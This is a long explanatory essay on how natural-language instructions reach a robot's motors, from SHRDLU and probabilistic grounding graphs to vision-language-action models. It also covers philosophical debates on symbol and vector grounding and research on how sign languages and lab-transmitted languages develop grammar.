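# Instructing robots in human language: how words map onto a machine's internal states

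## How a spoken instruction reaches a robot's motors

Natural-language robot control means using ordinary sentences to tell a robot what to do. It is appealing because nearly everyone can already say what they want, whereas program code and touch screens require training. In *Robots That Use Language*, a survey of the field, Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues (2020) write that language also works best for people who are under mental strain or whose hands and eyes are busy.

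An *instruction* here is a sentence in a human language meant to determine what a robot does. A motor responds only to electric current, and the software that sets the current works with numbers, so something has to connect the word "mug" with the mug. That connection is the word's *grounding*. Roboticists still call the difficulty of supplying it the symbol grounding problem, the name Stevan Harnad gave it in 1990.

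A person might tell a robot with a camera and an arm, "Put the red mug on the shelf." The mug is on a table beside the shelf, along with a blue bowl. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. How the text leads to motor movement depends on the rest of the system, which engineers have built in very different ways over about half a century. These designs differ in where the machine stores the link between the word "mug" and the physical mug.

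### A programmer's table

SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote around 1970, carried out typed English commands using a simulated arm that could move objects in a world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. The program stored that world as a list of facts, such as that an object was a block, that it was red, or that it supported another object. Winograd wrote the meaning of each word as a small procedure that consulted or changed the list.

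SHRDLU had no mugs, so a programmer would have to add entries for "mug" and "shelf" before it could follow the instruction "put the red mug on the shelf". A grammar component then identifies "put" as the verb, "the red mug" as the thing to move and "on the shelf" as the destination. The procedures for "red" and "mug" search the program's list of objects for one that passes both tests and return a single item, such as OBJECT-1. The procedure for "put" finds free space on the shelf and calls further procedures to grasp, move and release the mug. If there were two red mugs, the search would return two items, and the program could ask which one the person meant.

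All of this is exact and open to inspection, but SHRDLU had no camera. OBJECT-1 was a mug because its entry listed it as one. On a physical robot, a programmer has to connect the entries to equipment. As the survey by Tellex and colleagues describes, "cup" may point to the output of an object detector, and "open door" to a motion planner that drives the arm. Systems with hand-made word lists of this kind, many of which translate the sentence into formal logic, can handle constructions such as the "it" in "Grab the apple, I want to eat it". They handle unforeseen phrasing badly and are hard to scale up, because somebody has to write every entry.

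### Fitted probabilities

Robots can learn some of those entries from examples. *Approaching the Symbol Grounding Problem with Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Tellex, Kollar and colleagues, 2011) describes a method called Generalized Grounding Graphs, which keeps the grammar of the sentence but replaces the programmer's definitions with probabilities. The main robot was a forklift, and the example command, "Put the pallet on the truck", has the same structure as the instruction about the mug.

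A parser first breaks the sentence into nested parts: an event ("put") with two arguments, an object ("the red mug") and a place ("on"), the place having an argument of its own ("the shelf"). The system pairs each part with a candidate from the world, written γ. For "the red mug" the candidates are the objects that a detector has found and entered on a map, m. For "on" they are locations, and for "put" they are sequences of robot actions. A yes-or-no variable φ records whether a part of the sentence and its candidate correspond. The probability of the whole reading is then a product with one factor for each part:

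p(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) = p(φ₁ | "put", γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, m) × p(φ₂ | "the red mug", γ₂, m) × p(φ₃ | "on", γ₃, γ₄, m) × p(φ₄ | "the shelf", γ₄, m)

To follow the instruction, the system searches for the candidates that maximize the probability that every φ is true. If γ₂ is the bowl, the second factor is small, which lowers the product.

Each factor adds up weighted evidence from features, which are yes-or-no tests that the designers write on the words and the candidates together. One feature checks whether the relation word is "on" and the lower object supports the upper one. Training gives each feature a weight μ, and the factor is proportional to exp(Σ μₖsₖ), where sₖ is 1 if test k succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a single feature of weight 2 that succeeds only when φ is true, the probability of a match is e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The factor for "on" depends on the two candidates but not on the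 words "the shelf", so what the system learns about "on" from pallets and trucks also applies to mugs and shelves. The model's mathematical structure therefore builds in *compositionality*, the property that a phrase's meaning follows from its parts and the way they are combined. The group's earlier model lacked this property. It treated "the door across from the elevators" as an unordered bag of words, so it could not tell whether to approach the door or the elevators.

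To collect training data, Tellex and colleagues paid online workers to watch videos of a simulated forklift and write the commands they would give an expert operator. The team then ran the trained system in a simulator and had people judge its behaviour. It correctly followed 54% of its thirty highest-confidence commands. When given correct parses instead of automatic ones, it correctly followed 63% of its thirty highest-confidence commands and 47% of the whole collection.

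Many of the errors came from too little training data. One worker wrote "the lonely pallet", and the system had no weights for "lonely" because the word never occurred in the training set. The meaning the model learned for a word, even one as plain as "to", also depended on who had used it in the training examples and in what situations. When trained on directions through an office building, the model placed the end of a path "to the truck" beyond the truck, probably because people in that collection wrote things like "walk to the end of the hall and turn left".

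### Learned weights

Most current systems drop both the parser and the hand-written features. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on many images and texts, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In the standard form of this training, people steer a robot through a task, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's *weights*, its billions of stored numbers, until its output resembles the recorded movements. *HuGe* (2026) also describes a rival family, world-action models, which start from networks that predict video.

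**Tokens.** Software splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers are arbitrary; "mug" might be 23,411. The software also divides the camera image into squares called patches. A 224-by-224-pixel image gives 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the mug might cover a dozen of them.

**Embeddings.** The network replaces each token number with a list of perhaps 2,000 numbers, called its embedding. Training sets these lists, and words that people use in similar ways, such as "mug" and "cup", end up with similar ones. An image encoder turns each image patch into a list of the same length, so the network can do arithmetic that combines words and patches.

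**Attention.** At each layer the network computes three further lists from every position, whether word or patch: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update position i, it compares that position's query with the key of every position j it has access to, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the query, and the position receives the values v mixed in these proportions. Suppose that the position of "mug" scores 4 against a patch of the mug, 1 against a patch of the bowl and 0 against bare table. These scores are invented, and a real image has hundreds of patches. The weights are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the position of "mug" receives nearly all its information from the patch that shows the mug. The same operation can add information from the word "red" to the position of "mug". No programmer specifies these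 matches. A network repeats the step over dozens of layers, with many sets of queries and keys in parallel.

**Action module.** The last part turns the result into movement. Some VLAs divide each dimension of movement into, say, 256 steps and output a step as if it were a word. Others attach a second network that starts from random numbers and refines them, guided by the vision-language part, into a smooth series of positions. *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device to humanoid robots, describes one such arrangement. The model receives two head-camera images together with the body's posture and joint positions. It outputs a 1.6-second chunk of movement, consisting of target angles for the arms and hands and a speed and heading for the lower body. A separate controller keeps the robot balanced and converts the targets into commands for every joint. Once the chunk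 has run, the model computes another from fresh images. The instruction therefore affects the motors only by changing the targets that the controller tries to reach.

Three terms name the parts of this process that matter for what the words do. The *internal state* is the set of numbers (activations) a network computes while it processes an input. With 256 patches, seven word tokens, 2,000 numbers at each position and 30 layers, that is about 16 million numbers for one glance at the table. They change when someone moves the mug, while the weights stay as training left them. A *representation* is a pattern in the internal states that carries information about something and that the system can use. If some pattern shifts reliably as the mug moves from left to right, and later layers can use it to aim the hand, the network represents the mug's position. A pattern that shifts with the mug but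 that no later computation can draw on would fail the definition. The *policy* is the function that turns what a robot observes and is told into its next actions:

next actions = π(observation, instruction)

SHRDLU also had a policy, which was the whole program. In a forklift that runs Generalized Grounding Graphs, the policy is the search for the most probable reading of an instruction, plus the execution of the plan it finds.

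The designs differ in how someone would extend "mug" to cover steel tumblers. In a system like SHRDLU, the programmer edits an entry. With Generalized Grounding Graphs, the engineer adds labelled examples, refits the model, and can then see which features gained weight. In a VLA, the engineer can train on more recordings and test the result, but can't look up an entry for "mug" because the link between the word and the objects is spread over weights that also serve every other word and movement.

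### What robots can now do on instruction

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA on 10 November 2026 as the company's most capable. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists results for several, including one similar to the running example. Success at taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table rose from 29% with the earlier model to 75%. Success at closing the lid of a black toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

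Google DeepMind also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in assigned containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that a separate reasoning model ran the workflow while the VLA moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that Google had not disclosed how many trials the 96% success rate was based on. The figure also mainly measures handling, since a robot that repeats one sorting job can score well without showing that it would act differently if given a different instruction.

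Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes an earlier version of the reasoning model, which talks with people, plans the steps and then hands execution to a VLA. The VLA may therefore receive the reasoning model's words instead of the person's, which adds a stage at which "the red mug" could be changed to something else.

General-purpose language models, not built specifically for robots, can now control them too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, such as carrying a box from a table to a shelf, the model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes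 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at adding numbers on an abacus. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry in the washing machine. Part of the policy here is code that a person can read, although learned weights still determine what the model writes.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, ranks general language models first and second in the company's index, ahead of every architecture designed specifically for robot control. On five benchmarks, the best policy could be relied on for four out of five attempts or more at 25% of the tasks, and three months later at 43%. Playground still counts most real-robot tasks as unsolved.

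A model can follow instructions well and still handle objects poorly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated contest in which four general models far outscored dedicated robot policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding, but all four lost to a dedicated policy at jobs such as opening doors and pouring. One model identified a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. When the testers added a hint to hold it by the handles, the robot raised it cleanly with both hands. Whatever the network had connected with "pot" was enough to find one, but not to pick it up without the hint.

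### Three questions about one mug

Even if the robot puts the red mug on the shelf, that doesn't show that it understood the instruction. "Mug" may refer to something inside the machine, or only the people around it may supply the reference, as Winograd did for OBJECT-1. It is also unclear which of the 16 million numbers the word picks out, and whether they stand for the mug, for any drinking vessel, or for red things within reach. The word may not even affect the action. If the people who recorded the training data always moved the mug and never the bowl, the arm may go to the mug whatever anyone says.

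## What it takes for a word inside a machine to refer to something

A word refers to something when it picks that thing out in the world, as "Paris" picks out a city. Printed words do this only because people use them that way, and the same was true of OBJECT-1 in SHRDLU. Philosophers disagree about whether it is true of every word and number inside a machine, including those in a robot that can fetch a mug.

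### Harnad's argument

In the 1980s an influential theory held that the mind works like a computer program and that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rules. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, argued that symbols and rules could not be enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. A symbol system handles its symbols by their shape alone. A program that searches for OBJECT-1 compares characters and needs no information about blocks.
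2. Its rules lead from symbols to other symbols, and never out to anything else.
3. People can interpret the symbols as being about blocks or mugs, but the interpretation comes from the people, as it does with a book.
4. The symbols in a person's own thoughts have meaning without an outside interpreter.
5. Thinking therefore can't be symbol manipulation alone, and some symbols must have a connection to things that are not symbols.

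Not everyone accepts step 4. Quigley and Maynard (2026) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* that the philosopher Daniel Dennett questioned whether anything has a meaning independent of interpretation.

Harnad illustrated the argument with a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up the word for "zebra" and finds the characters for "horse" and "stripes". Looking those up leads only to more characters, without end. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard, though code-breakers have done something similar using a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thought learning it this way as a first language would be impossible. He added in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. A language model trained only on text is in much the same situation.

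Defenders of symbol systems replied that symbols get their meaning once engineers connect the system to the world in the right way, for instance through a camera. Harnad answered that this understates the difficulty, because finding the objects the symbols stand for is nearly the whole task.

The proposed solution builds symbols up from the senses. A mug in view casts a shape on the eye, and the system keeps an analogue copy of it, which Harnad called an *iconic representation*. Comparing such copies is enough to judge how alike two objects look, but not to identify either one, because views of mugs shade continuously into views of bowls and jugs. To identify a mug, the system needs a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that reliably separate mugs from whatever people might confuse with them. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn to detect these features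 from examples and corrections. The name "mug" then attaches to the detector's output. Once "red" and "mug" each have a detector, "red mug" gets its grounding from those two words, just as someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify their first zebra from a description.

A camera with a classifier has roughly this equipment, yet Harnad did not count its labels as meaningful. In his view, a system that does no more than produce "mug" when a mug appears has "an inert taxonomy". For its symbols to have meaning, the system must also be able to combine names into statements, such as that the mug is on the table, and its behaviour must show that it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to.

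Harnad also limited the problem to theories of the mind. If a machine can do its job with symbols alone, there is no reason to require that the symbols mean anything to it. But he expected grounding to improve performance too in some fields, including robotics.

### Five things people call grounding

Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers such as the embeddings of words, rather than following hand-written rules for symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how such a vector could be about anything outside language. Replacing symbols with numbers doesn't seem to help at first. They adapt a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a superintelligent octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both of them. The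 octopus may use "coconut" correctly although nothing has ever connected that signal with a coconut. Bender and Koller expected the castaways to notice when they asked for something like instructions for a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière drop that part because language models now answer such questions plausibly, so the remaining dispute is only about meaning.

They argue that part of the confusion arises because researchers use "grounding" for five different relations. The table shows how each relation applies to the words "red mug" in three systems.

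| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Text-only language model | Camera with a classifier | Robot arm run by a VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation with the thing it is about | Disputed, since every link to a mug runs through human writing | Red mugs cause the label, but it is disputed whether the label is about them | Red mugs affect its internal states; whether the words refer to them depends on training |
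| Sensorimotor | A word with sensory or motor representations in the same system | None | The label with a pattern in the image | The words with image patterns and arm movements |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Mug" lies close to "cup", and "red" contrasts with "blue" | Very little beyond a list of labels | Whatever remains of the language model it started from |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of a word with another's | It can ask which mug someone means | None | Present only if the robot can ask or take corrections |
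| Epistemic | A word with a store of facts | Facts about mugs in a database or in its weights | None | A household inventory, if someone attaches one |

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that only referential grounding bears on Harnad's problem. Sensorimotor grounding ties the word "mug" to an image pattern but doesn't explain why that pattern is about a mug. A database entry about mugs and another speaker's use of the word need the same explanation. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they allow. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

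### Whether other people's senses are enough

In the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) says a word is directly grounded for a system if the system can recognise and handle the thing the word refers to. Most words don't need direct grounding. Harnad cites a study of dictionaries in which about a thousand directly grounded words were enough to define all the others. A text-only language model has none. People who are blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them, but Harnad doesn't consider them a counterexample, because they ground what they hear in their own experience of other things. A language model has no such experience.

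Coelho Mollo and Millière object that most people can refer to enriched uranium without ever having been near it. These people's thoughts connect with uranium through textbooks, teachers and news reports, and a language model could be one more link in that chain. Both sides agree that the chain has to reach the world somewhere, but Harnad thinks the system itself must make that connection for at least a basic vocabulary, while Coelho Mollo and Millière think other people can make it. The dictionary example does not settle this, because it shows that a learner with only text would fail to *understand* Chinese, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand anything. Harnad suspected as much, and wrote that they were talking about something other than what he had meant in his 1990 paper.

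Robot builders have a practical reason to side with Harnad. *Semiotic Schemas* (Roy, 2005) develops an account of word meaning from several working robots, one of which moved objects on spoken request, guided by vision and touch. In this account, words are grounded through the robot's beliefs. A robot has a grounded belief that a particular cup is on the table if the cup caused the belief, through light or contact, and the robot can use the belief to predict how its actions would affect the cup. The belief isn't directly grounded if the robot was only told about the cup, or if it saw the cup once and can never check again.

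Roy calls the structures that hold these beliefs *schemas*. Sensor and action links tie a schema to the environment, and further links handle attention, categorisation, inference and prediction. On this account, hearing "the red mug" would activate a schema that the robot can use to predict what it would see from the other side and feel when its hand closes around the mug. Roy also separates what words refer to from what a speaker wants to achieve with them. For example, "This coffee is cold" describes a cup of coffee and may also be a request for a hot one.

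Roy requires a robot to ground some of its beliefs without another agent in between, but not to check everything for itself. The reason comes from engineering, where robots that rely on a person's description of obstacle locations tend to run into the obstacles because the description never quite matches the room. This is a good argument about reliability but a weaker one about reference, since an outdated description of a mug is still a description of that mug.

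Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, hold that language models have *circumvented* the grounding problem without solving it. They draw the route from a question to a claim about the world twice, once for a person and once for a language model. People consult texts and interpret them, and can also experience the world directly. On the machine's route, software turns a question into tokens, the model computes an output, and a human reader interprets it. They count the result as sound when

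P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where h is the person's situation, P_AI(h) is the set of claims a reader takes from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that a well-informed person could draw from reliable texts. If the maker's leaflet supports only the claim that the mug is dishwasher-safe, and the model adds that it is safe in an oven, the extra claim falls outside the human set. Models succeed where the patterns they have learned happen to match what people have already worked out. Floridi and colleagues accept that some internal states may track features of the world, but consider this parasitic on human grounding: "inheritance is not possession".

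Floridi and colleagues' diagram has no arrow for experience on the machine's side and leaves the interpretation of the output to a person. The diagram makes their position clear, but it can't be evidence for that position, because the missing arrow is one of their assumptions. They extend the argument to robots because a robot processes digital representations of sensor readings and lacks the experience a person has. The first reason seems to apply to people too, since a human brain also receives signals from its sense organs and never the object itself. The difference must then be experience in the sense of consciousness, so the argument concerns consciousness more than reference. Floridi and colleagues call it contentious whether a sufficiently rich coupling of sensors and movement could one day count as grounding.

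### How an internal state could come to refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière take their own account from theories of how brain states represent things. It has two conditions.

The first condition is that the state carries information about the thing through some causal chain, as smoke carries information about fire. This is easy to satisfy, because every effect carries information about its causes. But it doesn't explain how a state could be mistaken. If a state responds to mugs and sometimes to jars, it carries information about mugs-or-jars, and this condition alone doesn't make the response to a jar an error.

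The second condition, which sets the standard of correctness, is that the state must have the *function* of carrying that information. A state gets its function from its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. Similarly, an internal state has the function of indicating mugs if evolution or learning kept it because it indicated mugs. If it responds to a jar, it fails to perform that function and so misrepresents the jar as a mug.

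Language models meet the first condition through human writing. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the later stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If these people prefer true answers, training keeps internal states that help produce them, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains. One network learned only to predict moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers found patterns in its internal states that encoded which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When they edited those patterns to represent a flipped disc, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

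The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training made the difference between meaning and its absence. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states mean anything doesn't depend on how impressive the system is, since simple animals have meaningful states too. A harder problem is that judges reward what they *believe* to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions, has states that refer, because its training rewards only correct matching. But this case differs little from that of the judges, since a person who writes "a red mug" under a photograph is responding to the mug about as directly as a judge who marks an answer as accurate is responding to the facts.

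The account also implies that reference makes no difference to behaviour. If a network started out, by coincidence, with exactly the weights of a trained model, it would produce the same outputs, so an engineer could not tell the two apart by testing them. But on this account nothing in the network would refer, because it would have no history.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, starts instead from what people can observe, since nobody can inspect the link between a word and an object in another person's head. People judge that someone is referring to Paris because that person uses the name appropriately, tells the French city from the one in Texas, accepts corrections and can return to the topic later. Rhee calls the structure of descriptions, memories, perceptions and uses behind this a *referential profile*. In this view, language models have at most a derivative form of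 reference, which they acquire when training turns traces of human language use into numerical relations. Rhee accepts that a word can inherit its reference through a chain of earlier uses, but notes that this doesn't explain how a model selects the right Paris in context.

For a robot, a profile for "red mug" might include picking out the mug when it is beside the bowl, recognising it after someone turns the handle away, and responding properly to "no, the darker one". Each of these abilities can be tested, which is an advantage over a theory about history, but Rhee doesn't say how much of a profile a robot needs.

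### What a body adds

SayCan, a robot system from 2022, used a language model to split an instruction into steps that the robot could already perform, and separate software carried them out. Nothing that happened to the robot changed the language model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body added nothing to what the model's words referred to.

Training a VLA changes the network that processes the words. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite models such as Gemini Robotics, in which training keeps some internal states because they help the robot choose actions that produce the right result. This holds only indirectly for the standard training method, which rewards similarity to recorded movements whether or not the mug reaches the shelf. Success affects the training only because the people who made the recordings usually succeeded. The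 link between the word "mug" and the mug therefore depends partly on human demonstrators, much as a language model's link depends on human writers. Rewarding the robot when the mug is on the shelf would make the link more direct.

A robot can also move correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose the red mug was on the left of the table and the blue bowl on the right in every recording, and the network learned to reach left. When told to put the red mug on the shelf, the robot does so perfectly, but only because the mug is on the left. This can happen even though the robot has a body and red mugs have affected its camera hundreds of times.

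The robot fails Harnad's behavioural test because it can't identify a mug on the right. The result is similar under Roy's conditions, since the robot may correctly predict that its hand will close on something, but the prediction has nothing to do with mugs. Under the theory of functions, if training kept the internal state because it carried information about the left side of the table, then the state performs its function even when the bowl is there and the arm takes the bowl. Inside this robot, "red mug" would refer to whatever is on the left. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this when they suggest that the contents of a network's states may be "alien". One could also say that the state was meant to find mugs, since the object on the left in the recordings was always the mug, and that it failed. Philosophers call this kind of ambiguity the indeterminacy of reference.

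Quigley and Maynard, who use "Pick up the red mug" as their opening example, propose measuring accuracy separately from the reasons for it. They switch a mechanism M inside the network on and off and compare how often the robot succeeds:

effect of M = average of [P(success | M on) − P(success | M off)]

They average over situations in which misleading cues no longer correlate with success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the left-reaching mechanism succeeds every time in the original layout, and that without it the arm picks one of the two objects at random. The effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which looks like a real contribution. If someone then places the mug at random, the mechanism succeeds only half the time and its effect falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A mechanism that responded to the mug itself would keep its effect of 0.5.

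The measurement concerns what a mechanism does now. Quigley and Maynard also ask whether training kept the mechanism *because* it contributed to success, which is much harder to establish. They trained a small simulated agent to follow two-word commands on a plane, where a colour named a landmark and a direction named a step away from it. The agent placed each individual word within 0.1 units of its correct meaning. On "RED WEST", a combination it had never practised, it missed the target by 0.58 units when the limit was 0.5, although adding its own interpretations of the two words would have brought it within the limit. Disabling the part that processed the direction word reduced its successes from seven of eight commands to none, an effect of 0.875. Even so, they could not establish why training had kept that part. Training might have kept it because it brought the agent closer to the target,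 whether or not the agent got within the limit. Since this is so hard to determine in a toy system that its makers can inspect completely, anyone is unlikely to determine it soon for a commercial VLA.

A body gives a robot contact with a particular mug, but it doesn't make the robot's words refer, and it may not be necessary for referring to mugs in general. A text-only model can be told about the mug on this table, but only a system with sensors can find it, notice that someone has moved it, or detect that the hand has closed on a bowl instead. Those signals help to ground the word only if training or the running system uses them to correct what the robot does. The left-reaching robot already had the signals, and a few dozen recordings with the mug on the right would probably improve its use of "mug" more than a better camera or hand would.

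## How people invent grammar, and whether machines do

A robot that connects "mug", "shelf" and "on" with the right things still needs grammar to distinguish "put the mug on the shelf" from "put the shelf on the mug", because the two commands contain the same words. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) uses the term "grammar" broadly, for any description of a set of signals that is shorter than a list of them. The alarm calls of vervet monkeys have no grammar in this sense, because no description of them is shorter than the list.

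Suppose a language needs names for 27 scenes, each with one of three shapes, three colours and three movements. If every scene has its own unrelated name, the language is *holistic*, and a learner has to memorise all 27 names. A *compositional* language needs only nine word parts and a rule for their order, and its speakers can describe scenes that nobody has described before. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", which readers understand immediately even though it doesn't appear in the books Google has indexed.

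Nearly everyone who uses a grammar learned it from people who already had it, and language models learned theirs from human writing. Inventing a grammar means developing signals with this kind of structure without a language to copy. Deaf people in Nicaragua have done this within living memory.

### Signing without a model

Some deaf children can't hear enough speech to learn it and never meet anyone who signs. They communicate with gestures they invent, which researchers call *homesign*. In *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts*, Coppola and Brentari (2014) followed one such child in Nicaragua, whom they call Julio, from age seven to twelve. They asked him to describe short scenes in which either a person moved an object or no person was involved.

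Established sign languages often use the shape of the hand to show whether a person is moving an object or it is moving on its own. In American Sign Language, a flat hand can represent a book falling over, while a hand shaped as if holding the book shows that somebody is laying it on its side. Julio used a holding shape for 82% of the scenes with a person, but an object shape for only 49% of the scenes without one. Adult homesigners make the distinction more consistently. Hearing people who gesture without speaking do not make it systematically as a group, so it doesn't simply come from communicating with one's hands. Coppola and Brentari conclude that this kind of structure can develop without any language to learn from, but takes years.

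In the 1970s, a new special education school in Managua brought together about 50 deaf children and adolescents. The teachers taught in Spanish, while the pupils communicated with each other in gestures and homesigns. These grew into Nicaraguan Sign Language, now the daily language of more than 1,500 people. Each new group of children learned it from the older pupils. The original signers are still alive, and people change their language little after adolescence, so researchers can compare today's adults to see how the language developed.

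In 2004, Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Aslı Özyürek compared how hearing Nicaraguans and different cohorts of signers retold a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans usually made one gesture that circled and descended at once, and signers from the first cohort mostly did the same. Later cohorts more often made two signs in sequence, one for the manner of motion (rolling) and one for the path (downwards). The cat rolls and descends at the same time, so the children could not have copied this division from what they saw. Signers can combine a separate sign for "downwards" with signs for other movements, such as walking or sliding.

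*Simultaneous structures in sign languages* (Loos, German and Meier, 2022) points out that one moving hand in an established sign language can still show where something goes (path) and how it moves (manner) at the same time. The step toward grammar in Nicaragua was that manner and path became reusable parts.

The same process appears in questions. Many sign languages use an eyebrow movement to mark questions with words like "who" or "where". Kocab, Senghas and Pyers (2022), in *From Seed to System*, filmed 34 signers from three cohorts and 16 hearing Spanish speakers as they asked someone for personal information. The signers' main marker was a furrowed brow, and its use rose sharply between the first and second cohorts. The researchers had expected signers to adopt whichever facial gesture hearing people used most often, held longest, or most often made together with the question word.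 But the furrowed brow was rare among the hearing speakers and did not stand out on the other two measures.

All the signers had used the language for many years by then, so anything that comes from practice should have appeared in every cohort. Differences that last into adulthood more likely come from how each cohort learned the language in childhood. The groups were small, with 10 to 13 signers each. Because the predictions failed, it is also unclear why signers settled on the brow furrow.

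### Passing a language along a chain

Three processes were at work in Managua. *Improvisation* is making up a signal for an immediate need, as homesigners do. *Interaction* is using signals with a partner, which favours the signals the partner understands. *Transmission* happens when new learners rebuild the language from the part of it they happen to see. Kirby calls repeated transmission *iterated learning*, in which each person learns by observing somebody who learned in the same way.

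Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith studied transmission by itself in a 2008 laboratory experiment. They made up random names for 27 moving coloured shapes and taught a volunteer 14 of them as an "alien" language. The volunteer then named all 27, including the 13 they had never seen. The next volunteer learned the language from those answers, and so on for ten volunteers in each of four chains.

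The languages became much easier to learn. In the first version of the experiment, this happened because they lost distinctions, so that one word might cover everything that moved sideways. In a second version, the experimenters removed duplicate names from the training material before passing it on. The chains then developed names made of parts, with a beginning for the colour and an ending for the movement. None of the volunteers set out to design this, or knew that their answers would go to anyone else.

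Kirby attributes the result to the *bottleneck*, the limited sample from which each learner has to rebuild the whole language. A learner can't guess an arbitrary name they have never heard, so a name missing from the sample disappears after one generation. But if several blue things happen to have names beginning with the same sound, a learner may extend the pattern to other blue things, and the next learner then sees more evidence for it. In computer simulations, structure develops faster when each learner sees less of the language, up to a limit.

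A bottleneck alone favours languages that are easy to learn, and the easiest has one word for everything, so there must also be some pressure to tell things apart. In 2008 the experimenters created that pressure by deleting duplicates. In a 2015 experiment by Kirby, Monica Tamariz and colleagues, it came from pairs of people having to understand each other. Successive generations don't seem to be essential, though. *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024) cites experiments by Limor Raviv and colleagues in which groups developed compositional languages within one generation when people had several partners and a growing number of things to talk about. A partner who missed the earlier conversations is in much the same position as a new learner. Larger groups developed more strongly compositional languages.

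### How much comes from biology

Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued in 1990 that grammar arose by natural selection. On this view, people whose brains were better equipped for structured language could communicate more and had more surviving children. Homesign supports the idea that individuals contribute a good deal to grammar themselves. So does the case of a deaf boy mentioned by Kocab and colleagues. His parents had learned American Sign Language only as older adolescents, but he came to use its grammar more consistently than they did. In experiments with inconsistent miniature languages, children also tend to make the rules more regular, while adults generally don't.

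Kirby thinks cultural transmission explains much of what has been attributed to genes, though he doesn't deny that biology matters. Compositional languages developed in simulations with very different kinds of learner, from neural networks to programs that search for rules. Results from the laboratory chains fit this view, but the volunteers already spoke a compositional language and could have carried its habits over. A sceptic could similarly argue that the programmers may have built a preference for structure into the simulated learners without noticing, and that transmission only brought it out.

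Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish made that preference explicit. In their model, a learner hears data d and weighs each possible grammar h by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

P(d | h) is the probability of the data if the grammar is h, and P(h) is the learner's initial preference for h. Suppose, with invented numbers, that learners start with probabilities of 0.6 for a compositional grammar and 0.4 for a holistic one. One time in five, the data fit both grammars equally well. Otherwise, the learner can tell from the data which one the teacher used.

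When the data are ambiguous, a learner's choice depends only on the starting preference. If learners pick each grammar in proportion to its probability, 60% of them pick the compositional one, and in the long run 60% of the chains have it. Transmission then reproduces the innate preference exactly, as the sceptic expects. But if learners always pick the more probable grammar, they pick the compositional one whenever the data are ambiguous. A holistic language then has a one-in-five chance of being replaced by the compositional one in each generation, and it never returns. After ten generations, 89% of the chains that began with a holistic language have become compositional, and after thirty, nearly all have.

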